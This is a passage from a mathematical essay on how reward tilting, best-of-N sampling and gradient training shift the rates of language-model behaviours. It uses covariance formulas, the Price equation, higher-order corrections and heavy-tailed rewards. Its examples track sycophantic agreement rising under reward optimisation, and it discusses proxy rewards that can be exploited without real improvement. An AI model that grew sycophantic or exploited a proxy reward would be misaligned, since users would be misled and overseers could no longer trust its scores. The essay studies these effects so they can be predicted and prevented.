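Suppose half the prompts are in French and half in English, and the model always answers in the language of the prompt. French answers have a reward of 4 or 6, with equal probability, and English answers have a reward of 1 or 3, also with equal probability. The tilt leaves the share of French answers at 50%, at any strength, because it moves probability only between answers to the same prompt, and those are all in one language. The pooled covariance between answering in French and the reward is 0.25 × (5 − 2) = 0.75, which would wrongly predict a rise to 57.5% at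 β = 0.1.

Pooling prompts can even reverse the sign of the covariance. Suppose a model sometimes hedges, or qualifies its answer, on two equally common prompts. On the first, it hedges 80% of the time, with a reward of 4 for hedged answers and 5 for direct ones. On the second, it hedges 20% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 2. Hedging lowers the reward by one unit on each prompt, so a light tilt makes hedging rarer, but the pooled covariance is +0.20 even though the covariance within each prompt is −0.16.

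An exact identity accounts for the difference:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' averages.

In the hedging example this is −0.16 + 0.36. The second term is positive because the prompt with more hedging also has higher rewards overall, which has no effect on a tilt. If the reward is learned from comparisons, the second term has no definite value, because such a reward includes an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. These constants change the pooled covariance but not the covariance within prompts.

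Soubki and colleagues pool their prompts, but they replace the reward with the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. Pooling does no harm there because this ratio averages to one on every prompt, which makes the second part of the identity zero. All of this assumes a separate tilt for each prompt, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one can change its answers to others.

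### Several rewards at once

Developers often combine several rewards into a weighted sum, for example one for correctness and one for brevity. Covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so if the total reward is λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …, then

Cov(g, total) = λ₁ Cov(g, r₁) + λ₂ Cov(g, r₂) + …

Lu and Jiang use this to explain how improving one objective can damage another. Suppose 15% of a model's answers to a question are correct and short, 35% are correct and long, 35% are wrong and short, and 15% are wrong and long. Half the answers are correct and half are short, so each property has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. If the reward gives correctness a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of λ, correctness changes at a rate of 0.25 − 0.10λ and brevity at −0.10 + 0.25λ.

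| Weight on brevity | Rate of change of correctness | Rate of change of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.525 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.65 |

When correctness and brevity have equal weights, both improve. When the weight on brevity is above 2.5, a light tilt makes the answers less accurate, even though correctness keeps its full weight. The total reward always rises, because its covariance with itself is a variance. A developer who watched only the total would therefore see steady progress both above and below the threshold.

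OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update would fit the same arithmetic. If sycophancy covaried negatively with the main reward and positively with the thumbs ratings, enough weight on the ratings would make the total covariance positive.

Raising an objective's weight always helps that objective to first order, because it adds a multiple of the objective's variance to its covariance with the total. Lu and Jiang's controller, COVER, uses a similar idea. During training, it tracks a running average of the covariance between each objective and the weight the algorithm gives each response, and raises the objective's own weight whenever that average falls below a target. Continuous tracking matters because the covariances depend on the current policy, so an objective that improves early in training may decline later under the same weights. In their tests on mathematics problems, COVER with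 its highest target reduced the drop in accuracy from its peak but did not eliminate it.

A penalty is a reward with a negative weight. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response subtracts λp(1 − p) from agreement's covariance, which therefore reaches zero when λ equals the gap. In the original London example that is 0.381. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that holds agreement exactly constant at a given β:

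λ = (1/β) × ln(mean of exp(βr) with agreement / mean of exp(βr) without it).

At β = 0.1 this is 0.416, a little more than the gap. They also prove that, among all policies that do not raise agreement, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to the unpenalised tilt. The penalty hardly affects warmth, which rises from 0.3 to 0.3283 with it and to 0.3290 without it. If warmth and agreement had a larger covariance, the penalty would slow the rise in warmth more.

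### The Price equation

The exact formulas for tilting and best-of-N are special cases of an identity from evolutionary biology. Consider a population of several types. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has a trait value zᵢ. After one round of selection its fraction is qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ, where wᵢ is its relative fitness. The new fractions sum to one, so relative fitness has a mean of one. The trait value may change as well, from zᵢ to zᵢ′. The change in the population's mean trait is

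sum of qᵢ′zᵢ′ − sum of qᵢzᵢ.

Subtracting and adding the sum of qᵢ′zᵢ turns this into

sum of (qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + sum of qᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

Since qᵢ′ − qᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − 1) and the mean of w is one, the sum on the left is the covariance of w and z. The result is the Price equation:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) + mean of w × (z′ − z).

The covariance, or selection term, is the effect of some types becoming more common and others less common. The remaining part, the transmission term, is the effect of changes within types, such as offspring differing from their parents.

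For a language model, the types are responses, the fractions are their probabilities and the trait is the behaviour statistic g. In the selection term, setting w = exp(βr)/Z gives the exact formula for a tilt, and setting w = N × U^(N−1) gives the exact formula for best-of-N. The transmission term is zero because a response is a fixed text. As Soubki and colleagues observe, a sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model writes it. The transmission term can matter if the trait is inside the network, such as the strength of a signal while the model processes a response, because training can change that signal even when the text doesn't change.

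*Price's equation made clear* cautions that although every kind of selection can be written as a covariance, a covariance does not always represent selection. The pooled covariance in the French example was a real statistical association, but it did not represent selection, because reward differences between prompts do not affect the relative fitness of responses to the same prompt. For a light tilt, relative fitness is approximately 1 + β × (reward − its mean on that prompt), so the effect of selection depends on the covariance within prompts.

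### From Fisher to learning algorithms

The equation's best-known ancestor is the geneticist Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, which states that natural selection raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version from the Price equation by making fitness itself the trait. Without mutation, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The earlier result that a tilt raises mean reward at a rate equal to the variance in reward has the same form.

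If two types with fitness 1 and 2 are equally common, mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so selection raises the mean by 0.25 / 1.5, or one sixth. The fitter type then makes up two thirds of the population. If a quarter of its offspring mutate into the other type, mutation lowers the mean by 2/3 × 1/4, which is also one sixth. The selection and transmission terms cancel, so mean fitness doesn't change. Harris stresses that mean fitness need not increase when mutation is substantial.

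Fisher's theorem refers to genetic variance because offspring do not inherit every advantage. A plant may produce more seed because it stands in a sunny spot, but its seedlings do not inherit the spot. *The Price Equation Program* separates the variance in fitness into inherited and environmental parts, and only the inherited part contributes to the change that selection passes on. In a tilt, each response keeps its reward, so all the variance in reward contributes to the change.

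The equation is named after George Price, who published it in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), a two-page communication in *Nature*. The paper dealt mainly with genetics, but Price presented this as an application of a general treatment of selection. He gave the example of students whose chance of passing a course varies with their IQ. If the course barely changes anyone's IQ, the equation applies with passing in place of survival, and the transmission term is close to zero. Later researchers found that the equation connected much of the existing theory. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, it yields both Fisher's theorem and the breeder's equation, which predicts how far a trait responds to selective breeding.

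Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait changes others. Darwin attributed these unintended effects to "the mysterious laws of correlation", in a passage that Soubki and colleagues quote. They also describe how the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes from 1959, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts.

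The foxes are a close parallel to tilting only if some of the early animals already had these features and were tamer than average, in which case the selection term accounts for the change. If no fox in a generation had floppy ears, the covariance between floppy ears and tameness was zero, and the first appearance of floppy ears belongs to the transmission term. Tilting has no equivalent of this, because it cannot produce a response that the base policy never gives.

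Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation to the algorithms that train neural networks. His population consists of alternative settings of a model's parameters instead of responses. For a single parameter θ, the selection term is Cov(w, θ), which equals the variance of θ multiplied by the slope of fitness on θ, the slope being that of a least-squares line. With several parameters, the variance becomes a matrix M of variances and covariances, and the slopes become a list f. Adding the other sources of change gives

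change in mean parameters = M f + b + ξ.

Frank calls f the force and M the metric, because M determines how far a given force moves each parameter. The bias b covers changes that do not come from selection, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

The product M f also separates two reasons why a trait might rise, and it works for behaviours as well as parameters. In the original London example, warmth and agreement each have a variance of 0.21 and their covariance is 0.01. Fitting the reward to both at once gives slopes of 1.32 for warmth and 0.32 for agreement. Agreement's covariance with the reward is then

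0.21 × 0.32 + 0.01 × 1.32 = 0.067 + 0.013 = 0.08.

About a sixth of the feature's rise comes from its association with warmth, and the rest comes from its own slope. That slope is also only a statistical association, because it could reflect a third feature that the fit leaves out.

If all the parameter settings in Frank's population lie close together, the slopes become gradients, and the formula describes an algorithm that updates a single set of parameters. Different choices of M then give different algorithms. Ordinary gradient descent scales every direction equally, while Newton's method scales by the inverse of the local curvature. Adam adjusts the scale for each parameter and adds momentum as a bias. Bayesian updating also fits the scheme if each setting's relative fitness is the likelihood of the data under that setting divided by the average likelihood.

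The Price equation holds for any change. Frank describes it as purely descriptive because it defines relative fitness as the ratio of the new frequency to the old one. In the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, the change calculated from the equation overlapped the observed curve, as it must when the probabilities are exact. To forecast a change, we need to know the relative fitness beforehand. Exponential tilting gives it as exp(βr)/Z, so the covariance rule, unlike the Price equation, can be wrong about a real model.

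## Where the straight-line prediction fails

At β = 1, the first-order prediction for agreement in the London example is 0.38, but the exact rate is 0.474. The line misses more than half of the rise because it keeps the slope at its starting value of 0.08. The true slope at any β is the covariance between agreement and reward under the tilted policy. This covariance changes as the tilt moves probability between responses, and it reaches 0.26 by β = 1.

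### The second-order term

Differentiating the covariance gives the rate at which the slope changes. Let E stand for an average under the tilted policy, G and m for the means of the behaviour and the reward, and V for the variance of the reward. Then Cov(g, r) = E[gr] − Gm. A tilt changes the mean of any statistic at a rate equal to that statistic's covariance with the reward. For the product gr this rate is E[gr²] − mE[gr], for G it is Cov(g, r), and for m it is V. Therefore

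d Cov(g, r) / dβ = E[gr²] − mE[gr] − m Cov(g, r) − GV,

and multiplying out E[(g − G)(r − m)²] gives the same expression. Starting from the base policy, the change in the behaviour is then

change in g ≈ β Cov(g, r) + (β²/2) × E[(g − mean g)(r − mean r)²],

with all averages taken under the base policy. For agreement, the expectation in the second term adds up as follows.

| Response | Base probability | g − 0.3 | (r − 1.4)² | Product |
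|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects plainly | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.16 | −0.0240 |
| Corrects warmly | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.36 | −0.0216 |
| Agrees plainly | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.0224 |
| Agrees warmly | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.56 | 0.1792 |

The sum is 0.156, so at β = 1 the second-order estimate is 0.3 + 0.08 + 0.078 = 0.458, much closer to the exact 0.474. Nearly all of the correction comes from the warm agreement, whose reward is far from the mean. Because the formula squares the distance from the mean, unusually low rewards contribute in the same direction as unusually high ones. If a behaviour is common among low-reward responses, a tilt makes it rarer, but the fall soon slows as those responses become rare.

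For warmth, the expectation is 0.196, which raises the estimate at β = 1 from 0.58 at first order to 0.678 at second order. The exact rate is 0.647, so this time the second-order estimate is too high, but it is still closer than the first-order one. Third-order and later terms also matter at this strength.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, let v₁ be the variance of the reward among responses with the behaviour and v₀ the variance among those without it. With p, μ₁ and μ₀ as before, the expectation becomes

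p(1 − p) × (v₁ − v₀ + (1 − 2p)(μ₁ − μ₀)²).

The line therefore bends if the rewards vary more in one group than in the other, or if the behaviour starts far from a rate of one half. For agreement, the difference in variance contributes 0.685 to the bracket and the base rate contributes 0.058. For warmth, the difference in variance contributes 0.222 and the base rate 0.711.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, express the same correction in terms of the KL divergence, d:

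change in g ≈ A√d + Bd.

A is √2 × Cov(g, r)/σ, the coefficient in the previous section's square-root law. B is the second-order expectation divided by σ², minus a correction for skew of 2 Cov(g, r)κ/(3σ⁴), where κ is the mean cubed deviation of the reward from its average. The correction is needed because the same tilt produces more divergence when the reward has a long upper tail. For agreement, A is 0.171 and B is 0.242. At β = 1, where d is 0.335, the first term alone predicts a rise of 0.099 and the two terms together predict 0.180. The exact rise is 0.174.

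The researchers tested the formula on summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. The tilt reweighted a fixed pool of texts, so no model was trained. In most tests, one person's ratings were the reward and the average of the other people's ratings was the quantity to predict. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the curve for the rest, up to a divergence of 0.1 nats. The two-term forecast had a smaller error than A√d alone in every collection, and in a test with GPT-4o's scores as the reward. However, the main tests pooled texts across prompts, so some of the gain could have come from favouring prompts with better answers, which a separate tilt for each prompt cannot do.

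### When the line is exact

If the behaviour and the reward are jointly Gaussian, the first-order prediction is exact at every β. For such a pair,

ln E[exp(βr + sg)] = β × mean r + s × mean g + ½(β²σ² + 2βs Cov(g, r) + s² Var(g)),

where the averages are under the base policy. The derivative of the left side with respect to s, at s = 0, is the mean of g under the tilt. On the right side the derivative is mean g + β Cov(g, r), with no β² term or anything higher. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the same property of the Gaussian to find an exact reward that allows for uncertainty, although there the distribution describes doubt about the score of a single response.

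A weaker condition is enough. The prediction is exact if the reward is normally distributed and the average of g at each reward level is a straight-line function of the reward, even if g itself is not Gaussian. A tilt changes how often each reward level occurs but not the mix of responses within a level, so the average of g at each level stays the same. A tilt also moves a normally distributed reward up by βσ² without changing its shape.

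No yes-or-no behaviour can satisfy this condition, because its rate must stay between 0 and 1 at every reward level, and a sloping line eventually leaves that range. The first-order prediction for warmth passes 1 at β = 2.5. For another example, suppose the reward is normally distributed and a behaviour occurs only in the 2.3% of responses that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, and in all of them. A tilt with βσ = 1 shifts the reward distribution up by one standard deviation, which raises the behaviour's rate to 15.9%. The first-order prediction is 7.7%, and the second-order estimate is 13.1%.

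Real rewards can also be skewed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. But each text began with five random tokens, so this distribution mixes many prompts, while a tilt depends on the distribution for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores for three prompts separately, and the skew varied between prompts.

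Departures from normality also affect the divergence between tilts toward two different rewards. If the rewards are jointly normal, this divergence is β²/2 times the variance of the difference between them. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, show without assuming normality that this is still the leading term for small β, with an error of order β³. Karczewski and colleagues give an exact formula, which replaces the base variance with a weighted average of the variances under intermediate tilts. If we lower the reward for the warm agreement in the London example from 3 to 2, the difference between the old and new rewards has a base variance of 0.09, so the approximation at β = 1 is 0.045 nats. The divergence of the new tilted policy from the old one is 0.089 nats. It is larger than the approximation because both tilts make the warm agreement, where the two rewards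 differ, more common.

### A prediction with the wrong sign

A strong tilt can make a behaviour more common even when the first-order prediction is that it becomes less common. Suppose half of the base policy's responses show some behaviour. Responses without it always get a reward of 1. Responses with it get 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise, so their mean reward is 0.5. The covariance between the behaviour and the reward is 0.25 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.125. At β = 1, the first-order prediction is therefore that the behaviour's rate falls from 0.5 to 0.375, but the true rate rises to 0.853.

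| β | First order | Second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.490 | 0.491 |
| 0.3 | 0.463 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.508 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.656 | 0.853 |

The behaviour becomes slightly rarer at first. Its rate reaches a minimum of 0.489 at β = 0.16, returns to 0.5 near β = 0.30 and keeps rising from there. The rise comes from the responses that earn 5, which make up 5% of the base policy's output. The tilt multiplies their weight by only 1.6 at β = 0.1, but by 148 at β = 1, where they make up 80% of the output. The second-order estimate also falls and then rises, but it doesn't return to 0.5 until β = 0.44, and it is well below the true rate at β = 1.

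Shapira and colleagues give a similar example with the groups swapped, so that a light tilt raises the behaviour and a strong one lowers it. Their exact criterion for a yes-or-no behaviour compares the mean of exp(βr) in the two groups. In the earlier example, at β = 1, that mean is 15.7 for the group with the behaviour and 2.7 for the group without it, so the behaviour rises.

Under best-of-N sampling, the rate of the behaviour also falls and then rises. The selected response shows the behaviour if at least one draw has a reward of 5 or if every draw has a reward of 0, which gives a rate of 1 − 0.95^N + 0.45^N. The rate falls from 0.50 at N = 1 to 0.30 at N = 2 and 0.23 at N = 4, then rises and first exceeds one half at N = 14.

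In the tilting example, the covariance becomes positive at β = 0.16. A developer who kept measuring it, as Lu and Jiang do during training, would have a warning well before the behaviour rose above its original rate. Repeating the measurement does not always help. In the training runs of *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), first-order estimates mostly predicted gains even while the measured reward was falling.

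If the reward has a known range, we can also calculate how light a tilt must be for the predicted direction to be right. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. For a behaviour scored between 0 and 1, the distance of g from its mean is at most 1, and the variance of the reward is at most R²/4 under any policy. The second derivative is therefore never larger than R²/4 in size, so the first-order prediction is off by at most β²R²/8. This error is too small to change the sign as long as

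β < 8 × |Cov(g, r)| / R².

The limit is 0.56 for warmth in the London example, 0.16 for agreement and 0.04 for the behaviour that reverses. The limit is conservative, since the last behaviour does not reverse until β = 0.30.

### Rare behaviours grow by multiplication

The probability of a rare behaviour can depart from the straight-line prediction even when rewards don't vary within each group. Suppose every response with the behaviour has reward μ₁ and every response without it has reward μ₀. The log-odds of the behaviour then rise in a straight line, by β(μ₁ − μ₀), as in the earlier case with two possible responses, so the tilt multiplies the odds by exp(β(μ₁ − μ₀)).

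When the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the reward advantage is 1, a straight line in the log-odds predicts very different rates from a straight line in the rate itself.

| β | First order | Second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.0146 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0061 | 0.69 |

The first-order prediction rises by about 0.0001 per unit of β, but the actual rate multiplies by about 2.7 per unit while the behaviour is still rare. The actual rate passes one half at β = 9.2. Adding the second-order term barely helps, because a polynomial with only a few terms can't stay close to an exponential as β grows.

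The usual measures of optimisation pressure stay small despite this growth. At β = 5 the behaviour is 146 times as common as in the base policy. But the standard deviation of the reward is only 0.01, so β times the standard deviation is 0.05, less than the 0.066 for the London example at β = 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.058 nats, also less than best-of-2 produced in that example. Best-of-2 could at most double the frequency of the rare behaviour.

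When rewards vary within the groups, the exact change in log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the two means of exp(βr). Expanding this for small β gives

change in log-odds ≈ β(μ₁ − μ₀) + (β²/2)(v₁ − v₀).

Working in log-odds removes the curvature that comes from the base rate and leaves only the curvature from unequal spread. In the London example at β = 1, the two-term estimate is more accurate for both behaviours in log-odds than in the rate itself.

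| Behaviour | Two terms, rate | Two terms, log-odds | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.458 | 0.469 | 0.474 |
| Warmth | 0.678 | 0.645 | 0.647 |

In the reversal example, where a few responses have much higher rewards than the rest, the log-odds version does no better. It gives 0.651 at β = 1, far below 0.853.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Every expansion in β assumes that the normaliser, Z(β), is finite for small β. Lu and Jiang state this as a condition of their covariance law. Choi and colleagues require either bounded quantities or a corresponding normaliser whose logarithm is smooth near zero. A heavy-tailed reward violates both conditions. Kwa and colleagues define a distribution as heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without limit as x increases.

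A reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1 has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. Its covariance with any yes-or-no behaviour is therefore finite, and so is the first-order prediction. But Z(β) is the integral of exp(βx) × 3/x⁴ over all x above 1. At β = 0.1, this product shrinks until x = 40 and then grows without limit, so the integral is infinite. The integral is also infinite at every other positive β, however small, so the tilted policy whose behaviour the formula is meant to predict does not exist.

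The penalised objective also has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches any mean reward, however high, at any positive divergence, however small. Their construction makes very high rewards slightly more likely. In the example, raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds about 15 to the mean and 0.02 nats to the divergence. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the mean, but only 0.0003 nats to the divergence. For light-tailed rewards, they prove that the gain must shrink to zero along with the divergence. They worry mainly about heavy-tailed error in a proxy reward, which could produce such gains without any real improvement.

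Exponential tails are a borderline case. If the reward exceeds x with probability exp(−x), the normaliser is 1/(1 − β), which is finite only for β below 1, so the tilted policy doesn't exist at β = 1. The mean reward under the tilted policy is also 1/(1 − β), so at β = 0.5 it is 2, while the first-order prediction is 1.5.

A language model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so strictly speaking its rewards are bounded and every expansion exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, but treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. The slope at zero can then be correct but useless at the β a developer plans to use. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of 100 and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 0.2, the first-order prediction for the probability of the high-reward response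 is about 20 in a million, but the exact probability is 99.8%.

The 2024 measurements gave little sign of tails this heavy. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal scores for Llama's texts. They also used Starling to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the tail of those scores was heavier than normal but possibly still light. Finally, they searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. They examined only two reward models, and neither result rules out rare high-scoring responses that the search missed.

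### Behaviours missing from the sample

Estimating a covariance under the base policy requires a sample of its responses. If no response in the sample shows the behaviour, g is zero for all of them and the sample covariance is zero, whatever reward the behaviour would have received. That zero is not evidence that the behaviour and the reward are uncorrelated. A behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is absent from 90% of samples of 1,000 responses, and from 37% of samples of 10,000.

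In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a tilt to measure how often a model produces a rare behaviour. They tilt the model's output toward the behaviour so that it becomes common in the sample. They then weight each response by its base probability divided by its probability in the tilted sample, which recovers the behaviour's frequency under the base policy. Their example is a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, tilted by a readability score to find passages that are unusually hard to read. The method needs a numerical score for the behaviour, and producing tilted samples from a large model takes a lot of compute.

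Other methods estimate rare probabilities across prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that searching for prompts that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal signals, and that both methods beat plain sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the highest probabilities that a model assigns to an output across 100 to 1,000 prompts. Its forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a threshold had an average log error of about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a log-normal fit.

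Extrapolation becomes harder to trust as events become rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the QLD estimator overestimated probabilities most for the rarest events, while an alternative was less biased but its estimates varied more. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) claims accuracy only for the range where direct sampling could confirm its estimates.

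Calculating the covariance requires both the base rate and the gap in mean reward between responses that show the behaviour and those that don't. A developer can obtain responses that show the behaviour by asking a model for them. Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to produce 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared their scores. They warn that the instructions may also have changed the style of the responses, so style could account for part of the gap. Instructed responses may also differ from those the base policy would produce without such instructions, especially in how often they earn an exceptional reward.

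### Checks before using the line

A reader with a sample of scored responses can start by dividing the second-order term by the first-order one:

β × E[(g − mean g)(r − mean r)²] / (2 × Cov(g, r)).

For agreement in the London example, this ratio is 0.10 at β = 0.1 and 0.98 at β = 1. In the reversal example, it is −0.23 and −2.25 at the same two values of β, and the minus sign means the second term opposes the first. For the behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 2.5 at β = 5. Once the ratio's magnitude is close to 1, the first-order prediction is not a usable estimate.

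A low ratio is reassuring only if the sample includes the responses that matter. In the reversal example, a sample of 20 responses has a 36% chance of containing none that earn a reward of 5. Without any of those responses, the rewards within each group look constant, and if the sample splits evenly between the groups, the estimated second-order term is exactly zero.

The upper tail of the reward therefore needs its own check, done separately for responses with and without the behaviour. One way is to plot the logarithm of the fraction of responses scoring above x, as a function of x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a lighter tail bends downward, and a heavy tail flattens out. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a plot for the scores of incorrect responses. It also proves that a pool of responses is not enough to guarantee how best-of-N behaves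 when N is larger than the pool, because the responses that decide the outcome may be too rare to appear in it.

Weighting each sampled response by exp(βr) also helps, because it shows whether a few responses have most of the total weight. The effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures this. In the reversal example, it is about 98% of the actual sample size at β = 0.1 but only 8% at β = 1. Choi and colleagues advise restricting the forecast to a smaller range of divergence when the effective sample size is small.

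If a behaviour never appears in n independent responses to a prompt, its base rate is unlikely to be above about 3/n, because a behaviour that common would be absent from all n responses only about 5% of the time. A tilt multiplies the odds of any behaviour by at most exp(βR), where R is the range of the reward. After 10,000 responses without an instance, the rate under the tilt is therefore at most about 0.04% if βR is 0.2, 4% if βR is 5, and 87% if βR is 10. If the range of the reward is unknown, this calculation gives no limit.

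## Training a network instead of reweighting its outputs

A tilt leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two responses unchanged if they have the same reward, but training a neural network usually changes it. All the network's responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes one response more likely usually changes the probabilities of others, including responses to prompts outside the training set. The covariance rule is then a special case of a more general rule.

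### The inner product of two gradients

Write θ for the network's parameters, m(θ) for the mean reward and G(θ) for the mean of a behaviour statistic. The gradient ∇m lists how fast the mean reward rises as each parameter increases, and ∇G does the same for the behaviour. A step of gradient ascent with step size η adds η∇m to the parameters. To first order,

change in g ≈ η × (∇G · ∇m).

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The behaviour rises if this sum is positive and falls if it is negative.

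Lu and Jiang bound the error of this estimate. If ∇G changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space, then

change in g ≥ η (∇G · ∇m) − (L/2) η² |∇m|²,

where |∇m| is the length of the gradient. With a positive inner product, the behaviour is therefore certain to rise for any η below 2(∇G · ∇m) / (L|∇m|²). In practice nobody knows L for a large language model, so the result guarantees that a small enough step exists without saying how small it is.

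The choice of optimiser can also determine whether a behaviour increases or decreases. Suppose a network has two parameters, with ∇m = (3, 1) for the mean reward and ∇G = (1, −2) for the behaviour. The inner product is 3 − 2 = 1, so plain gradient ascent on m increases the behaviour. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The step is then roughly proportional to (1, 1), so the behaviour changes in proportion to 1 − 2 = −1 and decreases. Both steps raise the mean reward.

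To compare the rule with the covariance, let h(y) be the gradient of ln π(y), the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)h(y), and the average of h is zero,

∇G = sum of π(y) (g(y) − mean g) h(y),

and ∇m has the same form with r in place of g. Their inner product is

∇G · ∇m = sum over pairs y, y′ of π(y) π(y′) (g(y) − mean g) (r(y′) − mean r) k(y, y′),

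where k(y, y′) = h(y) · h(y′). The number k(y, y′) measures how much a step that raises the log-probability of y′ also raises that of y. The covariance, by contrast, pairs each response's behaviour only with its own reward.

### When the step is a tilt

The two rules agree when every response has its own freely adjustable score, s(y), and the developer uses the natural gradient. The policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

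π(y) = exp(s(y)) / sum of exp(s(y′)).

An ordinary gradient step gives the largest rise in reward for a given distance in parameter space, while a natural gradient step does so for a given small KL divergence. Frank describes the natural gradient as combining the ordinary gradient with a different metric, the Fisher information, which measures how far a change in the parameters moves the probabilities.

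If each output y has its own freely adjustable score, the natural gradient step adds η(r(y) − mean r) to that score. This multiplies each output's probability by exp(ηr(y)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which is exactly a tilt of strength η. Lu and Jiang prove the first-order version of this result, in which a behaviour changes by η times its covariance with the reward.

When a network can't adjust every response separately, its natural gradient step is equivalent, to first order, to tilting by a substitute reward, which is the best least-squares fit to the real reward from the entries of h(y). Each behaviour then changes in proportion to its covariance with the substitute reward. If the fit is poor, this covariance may be negative even for a behaviour that has a positive covariance with the real reward.

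### Common responses count twice

Developers seldom use the natural gradient, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter. For a table of free scores, ordinary gradient ascent adds ηπ(y)(r(y) − mean r) to each score. The additional factor of π(y) arises because the gradient averages over responses the policy would produce, and common responses contribute more to that average. A given change in score also moves a common response's probability further, so the probability enters a second time:

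change in g ≈ η × sum of π(y)² (g(y) − mean g) (r(y) − mean r).

This formula has π² where the covariance has π. In the London example, it gives a rise of 0.063η for warmth and 0.023η for agreement, so warmth rises 2.75 times as fast as agreement instead of 3.5 times.

The squared weights can also reverse a prediction. Suppose a policy has twelve possible responses to a prompt. Response A has probability 0.4, ten responses labelled B have probability 0.03 each, and response C has probability 0.3. All except C show the behaviour, so the behaviour's rate is 0.7. The mean reward is 0.39.

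| Response | Probability | Reward | Change in score, tilt | Change in score, gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.39β | −0.156η |
| Each B | 0.03 | 1 | +0.61β | +0.018η |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09β | −0.027η |

The covariance is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.39 = +0.027, so a light tilt makes the behaviour more common. For the gradient step, the sum is

0.16 × 0.3 × (−0.39) + 10 × 0.0009 × 0.3 × 0.61 + 0.09 × (−0.7) × (−0.09) = −0.011,

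so the behaviour becomes rarer. The ten B responses have the best reward, but each is so uncommon that its score barely moves. Together they gain only about 70% of the probability that A loses. The rest goes to C, which lacks the behaviour and whose reward is below average.

The reversal is temporary here. If small steps continue with exact gradients, the behaviour's rate falls to about 0.683, then rises, passing 0.7 again once the step sizes add up to about 6. By then the B responses have become common enough to receive sizeable updates of their own.

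The same factor of π(y) produces the "squeezing effect" described in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024). For example, suppose four responses have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. One gradient step with η = 1 that lowers the log-probability of the last response raises the score of each other response by that response's probability.

| Before | After the gradient step | After a tilt that lowers the last response equally |
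|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.817 | 0.729 |
| 0.20 | 0.142 | 0.208 |
| 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

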